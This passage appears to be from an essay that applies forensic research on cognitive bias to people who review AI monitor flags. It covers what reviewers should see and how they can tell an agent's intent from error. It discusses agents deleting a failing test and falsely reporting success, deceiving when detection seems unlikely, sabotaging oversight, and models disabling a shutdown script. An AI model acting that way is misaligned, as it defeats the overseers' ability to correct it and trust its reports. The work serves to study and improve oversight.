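The three experiments involved only 28 examiners, but many more studies followed. Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed the field in 2019. Their review covers 29 studies in 14 disciplines, according to a summary by CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics. Eleven of the studies concerned fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* mentions digital forensics among the fields with similar effects. That field may be the closest to flag review, because its examiners also work out what happened from computer records.

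Cooper and Meterko counted a study as showing an effect if it found that confirmation bias had influenced analysts' conclusions. Among studies of practitioners and trainees, they counted an effect in 9 of the 11 that provided information about the suspect or the crime, all four that varied how analysts used comparison samples, and all four that revealed an earlier verdict. Each study counts equally, whether it shifted a few verdicts or hundreds, and a changed verdict is not necessarily wrong. The counts also don't support a line from the review, quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, that says all 29 studies demonstrated confirmation bias. Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 too flawed to provide useful evidence.

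Some careful experiments found no effect on examiners' conclusions. Hall and Player (2008), in *Will the introduction of an emotional context affect fingerprint analysis and decision-making?*, gave 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police the same poor-quality mark. Some read that it came from a murder and others from a forgery. Experts in the murder group more often said the case details had affected them, but the two groups reached much the same conclusions. Kerstholt and colleagues tested Dutch examiners on shoeprints in 2007 and on bullets in 2010. They also found no effect of background information, although their samples were small.

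One possible explanation for results like these, from Dror and Hampikian, is that context invented for an experiment influences examiners less than context they believe. Hall and Player's experts knew that they were in a study. This explanation is plausible, but it should apply equally to open experiments that did find an effect. Hall and Player also had more than twice as many participants as the three experiments by Dror and his colleagues combined. A lurid case description probably does not reliably change an expert's verdict, while a detail that points to a particular answer sometimes does.

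### Experts and the side that hires them

A flag reviewer may work for the company whose model she is judging. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts' judgments depend on who hired them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk scales, and deceived them about whether the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

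Most other evidence of this "adversarial allegiance" comes from real court cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that these cases cannot show why experts favour one side, because lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them, or experts may shift towards their client's side once hired. Murrie and Boccaccini's team assigned the side each expert appeared to work for, so lawyers' choices cannot explain the team's result.

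Later experiments have been less consistent. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse from a deliberately ambiguous file with no correct answer. Participants believed they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Among those who used the usual German method of assessment, credibility ratings out of 100 averaged 22 for the defence, 28 for the victim's lawyer and 24 for the court. Across the whole sample, the effect of the hiring side on ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

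The hiring side slightly affected which evidence participants considered most compelling. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's selection from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the victim's lawyer). Participants working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the victim's lawyer, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Each participant had also received a letter setting out the client's position, so the letter's arguments, rather than loyalty to the client, may have caused the difference. Two earlier studies shared a set of materials for creating allegiance, but only one succeeded in creating it.

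If flag reviewers respond in the same way, a developer that checks only their verdicts could miss a change in which transcript lines they rely on. The usual forensic client is also a poor model for an employer, because an expert who takes on one case risks less by disappointing a client than a reviewer does by repeatedly delaying her own company's releases.

### Why ambiguous cases are most exposed

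Context has the most influence when the evidence is unclear. In a 2005 experiment by Dror, Péron and colleagues, 27 students judged whether 96 pairs of fingerprints matched. Half the pairs were clear and half were too incomplete to judge with certainty. On the unclear pairs, students reported a match 47% of the time with no story and 49% of the time after reading about crimes such as burglary. The figure rose to 58% after stories and photographs of violent crime, and to 66% when the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed briefly on the screen. On the clear pairs, it stayed between 46% and 54%. Every student went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the rise.

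The experiments on professionals mostly suggest that context has more effect when a judgment is difficult or less standardised. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, five of the six verdicts that changed were on fingerprint pairs that other experts had rated difficult. Otzipka and Volbert note that the effect in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment was larger on the less standardised of the two risk scales, which leaves more to the expert's judgment.

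Signal detection theory predicts this pattern. If context changes how much evidence an examiner requires to declare a match, the verdict changes only when the strength of the evidence lies between the old threshold and the new one. The evidence for a perfect match, or for a blatant lie in an agent's report, far exceeds both thresholds. A company that tested its reviewers only on obvious cases could therefore find no bias even if context affected their verdicts on difficult ones.

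Experience may not protect examiners from bias, and Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that it can make bias worse, because experts have stronger expectations and pay attention more selectively. Examiners also can't easily tell when they are biased. Curley and colleagues describe a survey by Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror in which forensic examiners saw more bias in other disciplines than in their own, and the least in themselves. Asking flag reviewers whether a release date influenced them would therefore reveal little.

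### The dispute over this research

Curley and colleagues accept that context can influence forensic examiners but doubt that the experiments show how much it does in practice. Drawing on Cooper and Meterko's review, they point to small samples, statistical tests used on unsuitable data and missing details about how researchers assigned participants to groups. Some participants also knew more than others about the study's purpose, and people who guess that purpose may behave as they think the researchers want. In most experiments, participants also lacked the tools and procedures that examiners use at work. The examiners in the 2006 fingerprint experiments did use their normal equipment, but they were tested covertly, which is so difficult to arrange that the samples were very small.

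They also argue that bias doesn't always produce errors. In experiments they cite by Searston, Tangen and Eva, people became less accurate after learning a false association between case details and correct answers. A true association might have made them more accurate. But a more accurate examiner can still mislead anyone who combines her verdict with the background information that influenced it, as Thompson's criminalist's paradox shows.

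Christophe Champod, a Swiss forensic scientist, raised a different objection in a 2014 editorial, *Research focused mainly on bias will paralyse forensic science*. He wanted more research on the methods themselves, for example on which features of a print distinguish people and how strongly. Risinger, Thompson and others replied that laboratories could restrict irrelevant information while that work continued. Champod's concern is a reasonable one for AI flags too. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study could barely tell sabotaged research from honest research, and hiding the release date from them would not have made them better at it. But restricting information takes little effort, and a developer can try it without waiting for better detection methods.

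An experiment on forensic pathologists, who investigate causes of death, caused the most heated dispute. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) gave 133 pathologists the same medical facts about a young child who had died of a head injury. In one version the child was Black and had been in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and in the other the child was white and had been with a grandmother. Pathologists were more likely to rule the death a homicide in the first version.

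Many pathologists objected strongly. They pointed out that the child's race and the caregiver changed together, so the experiment could not show which had mattered. They also argued that the caregiver's identity was relevant, because a pathologist ruling on the manner of a death should consider the circumstances as well as the body. In a 2025 paper, Dror maintains that past experience of such cases can bias a pathologist even when the medical information is identical. He also suggests having a pathologist who does not know the child's race judge from X-rays whether the injuries are consistent with a fall.

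That suggestion resolves part of the disagreement by separating the reading of an X-ray from the ruling on how the child died. Who was looking after the child does not change what a fall does to a skull, so it should not influence the reading. It may be relevant to the ruling, provided that the pathologist is the person who should combine all the evidence. The objection about race and caregiver still stands, so the experiment is poor evidence of racial bias in particular.

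### Bias that passes from stage to stage

These experiments mostly tested one expert making one decision, whereas many people work on a criminal case. Dror (2025) describes two ways bias can spread from one person to the next. In a bias cascade, the same irrelevant information reaches several people. For example, a crime scene investigator learns that the suspect has a criminal record and tells the fingerprint examiner. In a bias snowball, each person who has been influenced adds a conclusion that influences the next. For example, a DNA analyst who knows that a witness has identified the suspect reports a match, and the fingerprint examiner then hears about both the witness and the match. People later in the process can also influence earlier conclusions, as when prosecutors press an expert to reconsider or reword a report.

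Dror's account is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, but it explains why several layers of checking may provide less protection than they seem to. Suppose a monitor and a reviewer each wrongly flag 10% of harmless runs. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmless runs will be flagged by both. If the reviewer reads the monitor's reason and accepts half of its false flags, the figure rises to 5%.

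Review of an AI monitor's flags could produce either effect. A cascade occurs if information about the agent's model having a reputation for deception reaches the monitor, the model that writes the summary and the human reviewer. A snowball occurs if the monitor flags an odd comment as suspicious, the summary then describes the agent as evasive, and the reviewer reads the transcript with both descriptions in mind. The safety team could then count much the same evidence three times.

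### From fingerprints to transcripts

Applying these experiments to people who review AI flags is an inference, and it is most convincing where the evidence is ambiguous. Tang and colleagues' study suggests that the cause of an agent's mistake is often as debatable as a smudged fingerprint. If context affects reviewers in the same way, it should influence their judgments about an agent's intent more than their judgments about whether the agent deleted a test.

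Reviewers of AI flags can have expectations like the ones researchers gave forensic examiners. A model's reputation resembles a suspect's criminal record, and a rumour that the flag came from a colleague's test resembles an alibi. Dror reports that fingerprint examiners see information about the suspect's criminal history in more than 40% of cases. No developer has published comparable figures on what its reviewers know.

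Reviewing a flag is a different task from comparing fingerprints, however. A fingerprint examiner compares two images and can mark the details of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. A reviewer must think of possible explanations for what the agent did and decide which fits best. The backward reasoning in the Mayfield case could still occur, for instance if a reviewer who suspects sabotage starts to read a vague remark as part of a plan. But recording her observations first would protect her less, because she needs some idea of what might have happened to decide what is worth recording.

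Experiments on forensic work that involves explanation are therefore more relevant, though there are fewer of them. *Justice at Risk?* describes a study in which crime scene investigators secured evidence differently depending on whether they had heard that the death was a suicide or a violent death. A reviewer faces a similar risk when a transcript is too long to read in full, because her expectations may determine which parts she opens. Otzipka and Volbert's finding about the selection of evidence is consistent with this, but their participants worked from a short case summary.

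It is also harder to separate relevant from irrelevant information when reviewing a transcript than when comparing fingerprints. A print examiner can do her job without knowing anything about the crime, but a reviewer who doesn't know what the user asked for, or which tools failed, cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake. The pathology dispute is a closer precedent than the fingerprint experiments because the experts in that dispute also disagreed about which circumstances were relevant.

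Allegiance to their employer could lead reviewers to excuse real misbehaviour or to see misbehaviour where there is none. A company that wants to release a model gains if reviewers explain misbehaviour away, but a safety team may hire people because they are good at finding misbehaviour, and those people may feel they ought to find some. An internal review also has no opposing side with its own expert, so either kind of error may go unchallenged.

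Finally, a reviewer's mistakes may go undetected. Investigators discovered the mistake about Mayfield because they had Daoud's fingerprints, and independent experts could confirm the correct answers in the fingerprint experiments. There is no equivalent record of what an AI agent intended. If an experiment gave two groups of reviewers the same real flags with different background information, it could show that the information changed their verdicts, but often not which group was right.

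## Whether to show the monitor's score, reason and summary

A developer can't stop reviewers from hearing rumours, but it designs the screen they work on. It therefore decides whether, before reading the transcript, they see the location of the suspicious passage, the monitor's category, score and written reason, and any AI summary.

A reviewer who sees the monitor's score, reason and summary may agree with a flag that is wrong, but without them she may miss misbehaviour that the monitor found. Researchers have measured both effects among exam proctors, fingerprint examiners, fact-checkers and people who review advertisements. Any advice for flag reviewers has to rely on studies of these other groups.

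### Proctors and false alerts

The closest parallel comes from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam. A model measures each test taker's typing rhythm and raises an alert if they seem to be copying text from elsewhere. A trained proctor then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the alert. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, planted false alerts among the real ones without telling the proctors. They attached these to 170 sessions in which the model had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct. The proctors rejected only half of the false alerts.

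Proctors had already cleared these sessions once, so the alert probably explains most of the acceptances. But some proctors might have disagreed with the first review even without an alert, and the experiment had no group that watched the same sessions again without one.

Duolingo then revised its written guidelines. The old version listed irregular typing among the signs that could confirm an alert, but the model had raised the alert because of the typing, so a proctor who upheld the alert for that reason was counting the same evidence twice. The new version dropped irregular typing, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. Five months after the first round, Belzak and colleagues planted false alerts in another 170 sessions, and proctors rejected 71% of them.

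Proctors also rejected more of the model's real alerts, 13% instead of 9%. Belzak and colleagues don't know how many of the real alerts were correct, so they can't say whether the extra rejections were mistakes. If all of them were correct, the proctors' d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. A proctor's acceptance of an alert would have multiplied the odds that the test taker had cheated by 1.8 under the old guidelines (91% divided by 50%) and by 3 under the new ones (87% divided by 29%). On that assumption, the new guidelines made the proctors both more cautious and better at telling correct alerts from incorrect ones. But the two rounds used different sessions, and other things may have changed in five months.

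The rate at which proctors rejected false alerts varied with the test taker's nationality. In the first round, they rejected 68% of false alerts about American, Canadian and French test takers, 40% of those about Indians and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. After the revision, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group contained only 15 to 30 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the first-round gap between Western and Chinese test takers is too large to be explained by chance. A false alert may be more convincing when it concerns someone the reviewer already suspects. If so, reviewers would find it harder to dismiss a wrong flag on a model with a reputation for deception than the same flag on a trusted model.

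### Rank and score

Fingerprint software searches a database and returns a list of candidates, with the most similar first. In a 2012 experiment, Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 of these lists, each with 15 candidates, during their normal casework. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong person, they were more likely to choose someone near the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. The software's scores for the matching prints had no effect.

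Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka tested the effect of scores more directly in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They showed 149 members of the public a surveillance image of a criminal beside the faces of three similar-looking, presumably innocent people, which facial recognition software had supposedly suggested. Each face came with a randomly assigned confidence score in one task and a randomly assigned detail about the person's life in the other. Participants rated how similar each face was to the criminal's and then chose one of the three or none.

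| Detail assigned at random | Average similarity (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Earlier convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Service in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| In prison when the crime occurred | 3.22 | 26.2% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they identified. The criminal record had a smaller effect on perceived similarity and a large effect on identifications. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number. They also note that the difference could be due to race, because all the faces in the score task were white and all those in the criminal-record task were Black. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to recognise faces of another race, so they may have been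 more open to bias in the criminal-record task.

The scores may also have been too similar or too easy to ignore to affect the choice. All three were high, and participants paid little attention to what they read. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when picking out the true statements from a list of six about the candidates. A single transcript's score at the top of a reviewer's screen would be harder to overlook.

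Together, the two experiments give only weak support for the common worry that a high score will decide the verdict. The evidence about rank is stronger because it comes from professionals at work. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) discusses removing the score and shuffling the candidates before examiners at the Dutch national police compare them, but calls for more research first. If a developer hid the score but sorted the queue by it, reviewers could still tell which flags the monitor had scored highest.

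### Hearing that someone has already decided

Unlike a score, a category or a written reason gives the reviewer an answer. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which people were given an answer before making their own decision. Each of 195 participants watched 36 short videos of a person walking down a corridor. After each video, they saw a photograph and said whether it showed the same person. Before a third of the photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional memory for faces, had said the person in the photograph was a match. Before another third, they read that the super-recogniser had said the person was not a match, and before the rest, that no super-recogniser had seen the photograph. The supposed verdicts were right half the time.

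The table converts the average scores into hit and false-alarm rates and adds the two measures from signal detection theory.

| Supposed earlier verdict | Matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 21.3% | 1.7 | −0.07 |
| Match | 83.5% | 24.5% | 1.7 | −0.14 |
| Not a match | 75.5% | 16.6% | 1.7 | 0.14 |

Participants' sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion shifted towards the supposed expert's answer. The shift was significant only when that answer was "not a match", which made participants reject more true matches as well as more false ones. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim) reports a similar asymmetry. Fingerprint examiners were more likely to call a print unsuitable for comparison if they knew a colleague had done so, but knowing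 that a colleague had called it suitable had no similar effect.

If that pattern holds for flags, a note that a case is probably harmless could do more damage than a note that it is suspicious. Monitors mostly produce notes that a case is suspicious, but the models that filter and summarise flags afterwards could produce either kind. A summary that calls a run "likely benign" might lead a reviewer to explain away real misbehaviour.

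Poorer video made participants less accurate but did not significantly increase the effect of the supposed verdict. The bias may therefore not be limited to unclear evidence, although most forensic experiments suggest that such evidence leaves more room for it. In earlier work that the face study cites, made-up answers attributed to face recognition software swayed people who had been told to disregard them, so telling reviewers to ignore a category on the screen is unlikely to be enough.

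### What reviewers miss without the findings

The best argument for showing a monitor's output comes from a company that makes video advertisements with AI. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks whether the product in each scene matches the catalogue photographs. An AI judge looks for errors, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, and describes each one on the reviewer's screen. The reviewer accepts or rejects each finding and can add others.

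A majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes across 60 ads when they could see the judge's findings. Two people who later reviewed the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had taken part in the first round two weeks earlier, and their rate fell from 57% to 19%. The other had never seen the ads and marked 38% of the scenes that the majority had marked. The judge had flagged 96% of those scenes.

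The comparison between 38% and 96% makes the judge look better than it was. The majority had marked those scenes with the judge's findings in front of them, and accepting a finding automatically recorded a mark, so their marks partly reflect agreement with the judge. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra marks were correct.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how many scenes were defective. On 120 scenes from different ads, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, the judge caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 clean ones. In the full round of 120 ads, it flagged 70% of scenes. If its hit and false-alarm rates were the same in both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the round were defective. That is close to the 60% that reviewers marked with the findings on screen, so people working without the findings would have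 missed more than half the defects. But if the judge wrongly flagged 60% of the clean scenes in the round, only about a third of the scenes were defective, and many of the reviewers' marks were wrong. The estimate depends too heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate, which nobody measured on these ads.

Reviewers rejected some of the judges' findings, including 153 of 187 flags about mispronounced words. Among findings about the product, they accepted 90% of those about garbled text but only 61% of those about shape, colour or markings. It is easier to check whether a label is legible than whether a shade of blue is right, so reviewers may have relied on their own checks where they could.

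Showing the findings may also help keep a tired reviewer alert. Without them, the returning reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the same person had marked a fairly steady 50% to 60%. Extra time alone did not close the gap, since the reviewer still marked only 35% of scenes when they spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad without findings. This evidence comes from one person, who was seeing the ads for a second time and may just have been bored.

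Both the proctors and the ad reviewers found more fault where a machine had flagged some. This was a mistake for the proctors, because the researchers had made up the alerts, but it may have been an improvement for the ad reviewers. A reviewer who is shown where to look can find a defect she would have missed, which raises her sensitivity. If she sees only a verdict, she has nothing to check, and the verdict probably just shifts her criterion.

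### Evidence without the verdict

If that distinction is right, a reviewer should do better with the monitor's evidence than with its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a judgment with a confidence score. They tested ten groups, averaging 72 people each, on sentences written by Google's Gemini models. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part of the fact-checker's output or two opposing versions of it. The main results cover 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its judgment was right only about 60% of the time.

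People who saw only the search results and quotations did best overall, with 73% accuracy. When the fact-checker was right, they were right 79% of the time, against 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did about as well as the unaided group (64% against 62%). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and judgments scored 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong, even though the screen had warned them that the rating could be incorrect.

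The other combinations are useful because a monitor's output can also be shown in parts. When the fact-checker was wrong, showing its judgment alone lowered people's accuracy, but the drop was not statistically significant. Showing the judgment with a confidence score lowered accuracy significantly (p = 0.042). Search results without selected quotations made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them. Showing an argument for each answer neither misled people nor helped them.

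The case against showing the reasoning with the verdict is stronger than the case for showing evidence alone. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with none, and the benefit of showing only evidence, in the form of quotations, had a p-value of 0.023. If no kind of help had any effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong nearly a fifth of the time. In a later round with more practised participants, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output, with judgments and confidence, now made people less accurate overall (p = 0.004). Flag reviewers do this work every week, so they may resemble the practised group more than the beginners.

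An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also compared ChatGPT's explanations with retrieved passages and found that people over-relied on AI when checking facts. In fact-checking, a quotation from a reliable website can settle whether a sentence is true, but in flag review, a quotation from a transcript can show that the agent deleted a test and may not show why.

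*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included questions closer to a monitor's work, including some about sabotage by AI agents and other kinds of deception. On 64 questions from the sabotage collection, a majority vote of untrained people was right 42% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 58% of the time. The people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. This is a reason to use both judgments, and to get the person's before the model's can influence it.

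Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, for the questions, across all subjects, on which the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. Because people did not become less accurate on the model's mistakes, this result is better described as a failure to help where people most needed it than as over-reliance, the term Xu and colleagues use. Participants also focused on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. Offering a reviewer two explanations for an agent's behaviour might therefore help little if the incriminating one always comes first.

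### What to show first, later or never

The following arrangement is a proposal that nobody has tested on flag reviewers. "Later" means after the reviewer has read the evidence and recorded a first judgment.

| Output | When to show it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the passage | First, in transcript order | Evidence from ads, fact-checking and fingerprints |
| Category | Later | Mostly inference |
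| Score | Later, or never to the reviewer | Mixed evidence from fingerprints, faces and fact-checking |
| Written reason | Later, though its quotations can come first | Evidence from fact-checking |
| AI summary | Later if she can read the transcript, otherwise first as a bare outline | Inference |

A reviewer may not find one deleted test in a million-token transcript unless something points her to it. The screen could mark the lines where the agent deleted the test and where it reported success, without describing either as suspicious. Marked passages should appear in the order they occurred, because ranking them by suspicion would risk the error that fingerprint examiners made with candidates at the top of a list.

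A reviewer who sees only the marked lines can still be misled by what they leave out. The user's permission to delete obsolete tests might be thousands of lines earlier, and a monitor that looks for misbehaviour is unlikely to mark it. The reviewer should therefore see the user's instructions alongside the marked passages, and should look at some unmarked parts of the run. The ad reviewers' experience suggests that she will otherwise miss what the monitor missed. The judge had not flagged 29 of the problems in scenes that more than one person had seen, and in 26 of those cases only one person had marked the problem.

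A category label such as "deception" helps a developer send the case to the right person and collect the right documents, but a reviewer who sees it also learns what she is supposed to find. The closest evidence is that showing fact-checkers a judgment alone had a weak effect, so the main reason to hide the category from the reviewer is that she can work without it. Whoever prepares the case can use the category, while the reviewer answers the same questions about conduct, permission and intent for every transcript.

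Asking reviewers the same questions every time also guards against automation bias when the AI flags nothing. In 60 of the 88 ad reviews where someone marked a problem with the script, the AI judge had passed it. Reviewers found those problems only because the screen included a question about the script every time.

**Score.** The score is mostly useful before review, when it helps a developer choose which flags a person will read. It doesn't show the reviewer what a line in the transcript means. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A monitor's score is a different measure and may be much more informative, as METR's tests suggest.

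An informative score should count towards the final decision, but only once. The person who decides what to do about the agent can use Bayes' rule to combine the score with the reviewer's independent reading. If the reviewer must also make that decision, she can see the score after recording her judgment, as Stewart and Kukucka propose for facial recognition. Any change she then makes would be on record.

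The monitor's written reason is the output most likely to mislead the reviewer, because it gives her both an answer and an argument for it. It can also include a connection she missed, so hiding it permanently would waste information. In the deleted-test case, a monitor might write that the agent "concealed its failure to convert a test". The developer could first show the reviewer only the two quotations behind that sentence: the note about removing a failing test and the claim that the tests were converted. She would make a first judgment on her own and could then read the monitor's argument.

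Software can check that each quotation appears in the transcript, as Jain and colleagues did with web pages, but not whether the quotations represent the transcript fairly. For example, the same two quotations would give a false impression if the agent admitted the deletion in a later message.

**AI summary.** No experiment has isolated the effect of a summary on a person judging an agent's conduct. METR warns that a model can adopt the agent's point of view, which could affect a summary it writes. In a related task, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller parts for people to answer. For conversations that might contain deception, the parts covered the surface subject, such as gardening advice, and never whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The method produced no improvement on any of the three deception collections. A summary could likewise cover everything the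 agent worked on but omit the act the reviewer most needs to judge.

A reviewer who has time to read the transcript should do so before she sees any summary. For longer runs, she could start with an outline that lists actions and links each one to its place in the log. The outline should describe actions ("deleted test file, then reported all tests converted") without interpreting them ("evasively reported success"). She should base any finding of intent on the transcript, not on the summary alone.

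Even without the score, reason and summary, the reviewer will know that the monitor flagged the transcript, since that is why it is in her queue. A developer can hide this only by mixing in transcripts that the monitor did not flag. At Anthropic's 50 readings a week, even five unflagged transcripts would take up a tenth of the capacity. But the developer would also learn how often its reviewers find fault with unflagged transcripts, and might catch some misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

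When an alert is live, though, the reviewer should see all the monitor's output from the start. Someone with half an hour to decide whether to pause an agent has little time to form a judgment without it first, and a mistaken pause is usually easy to reverse. Her decision to pause should not count as evidence that the agent meant harm, because she had already seen the monitor's verdict.

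## Telling intent from error, misunderstanding and test conditions

A reviewer who has not seen the monitor's verdict still has to decide why the agent acted as it did. In the deleted-test case, the log shows that the agent removed the test and reported success. Calling the report a deception is a further claim about the agent's intent, and the reviewer needs to know what would make that claim true or false.

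### What a finding of intent claims

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo's movement towards Juliet to that of iron filings towards a magnet. If a card is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet.

A finding of intent about an AI agent can rest on the same difference. The agent did something in order to reach an outcome if the act served that outcome and the agent would have acted differently if the act had stopped serving it, if something had blocked the way, or if an easier way had been available. This definition is a proposal for reviewers, and no developer has published it as a standard. Its advantage is that people can test it by replay, running the agent again in the same situation with one feature changed.

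A finding of intent has to specify what outcome the agent intended. Suppose an agent was asked to convert a test but deleted it and claimed success. If, in replays, it converts the test whenever that is easy and deletes it only when conversion is hard, it deleted the test to finish the job. That doesn't show that it meant to mislead anyone. But if it also admits the deletion when the user plans to compare the old and new lists of tests, and claims success when the user doesn't, its report depends on the chance of being caught, which is good evidence of deception. If it makes the same false claim either way, a careless summary is more likely.

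A reviewer can make a finding of this kind without deciding whether the agent felt or wanted anything, or whether it has a lasting hidden goal. An agent can deceive one user to finish one job without any aim that carries over to the next, and a reviewer can rarely establish more than that from a single transcript.

Some agents don't aim to cause harm but carry on whether or not they cause it. They would do the same thing if it were harmless, so by this definition they did not intend the harm, but it would be odd to call the harm an accident. This is usually called recklessness. A review form that offers only "deliberate" and "accidental" has no option for recklessness, and Anthropic's most serious incidents of 2026 turned out to be cases of it.

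### Rival explanations and what would favour each

Before a reviewer concludes that the AI was pursuing an unauthorised goal, she should consider four less sinister explanations. The table lists the evidence that would support each one and the replay that would test it.

| Explanation | Evidence in the transcript | Replay, and the result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Instructions conflict, or none covers the act | State the rule plainly, and the conduct stops |
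| Lack of ability | Failed attempts at the permitted method, and errors that hurt the agent's score as well as help it | Make the task easier, and the errors disappear |
| Belief that the setting is simulated | The agent states the belief before acting and checks it | Show that the setting is real, and the conduct stops |
| Shortcut-taking to finish the task | The agent tries the permitted way first and turns to another when it fails | Open a permitted way, or let the agent give up, and the conduct stops |
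| Pursuit of an unauthorised goal | The conduct costs effort and does nothing for the task | Remove any benefit to the task, and the conduct continues |

These explanations can overlap. An agent that cannot convert a test has a reason to take a shortcut, and an agent that needs a shortcut may convince itself that the setting is simulated. Some replays also fit more than one row. For example, making the task easier would stop both honest errors and shortcuts, so the reviewer would need another replay to tell them apart, perhaps one that keeps the task hard but lets the agent report failure without penalty.

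### Seeing purpose where there is none

People may be too quick to infer intent. In *It's No Accident*, Rosset (2008) asked people to read short sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and say whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. Those who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often. When Rosset asked people to describe such actions in their own words, without mentioning accidents, they also gave more intentional readings, even for sentences like "She broke the vase". Rosset concluded that people assume purpose by default and need further thought to judge an action accidental. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) reported evidence against such a general bias, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

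Rosset's sentences described people, and nobody has repeated the experiment with AI agents. But a line in a summary such as "the agent deleted a failing test" has the same form, and a reviewer with a live alert has to answer quickly. If the bias carries over to AI agents, a bare list of actions could lead reviewers to see intent that isn't there, even when the wording is neutral.

Researchers may be prone to the same mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticised studies of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend. It compared them with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of those projects reported striking conversations, but when Herbert Terrace reviewed the videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim often copied signs his teachers had just made. The paper argued that research on scheming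 had similar weaknesses because it relied on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Summerfield and colleagues wanted the research to continue with more rigour.

A single transcript of an agent sabotaging its own oversight shows that this can happen, which is worth knowing about a rare but severe harm even before anyone has measured the rate. But sabotage requires intent, and without a comparison, a transcript can prove only that the agent disabled a safeguard, not why.

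### Shutdown resistance and an unclear instruction

An experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, shows how much a comparison can change the interpretation of a model's behaviour. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even though Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

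In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) re-examined the shutdown experiment. They read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also resisted shutdown, and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The instructions included two incompatible requirements, finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown, without ranking them. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did o3 and o4-mini.

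The models had still disabled the script on purpose, in the sense that doing so helped them finish the problems. The replays were strong evidence against the more alarming explanation, that the models wanted to stay switched on for its own sake, because a model with that aim should also have resisted under the clearer instruction. Such a model could in principle have complied because it suspected a test, but the result doesn't require that explanation.

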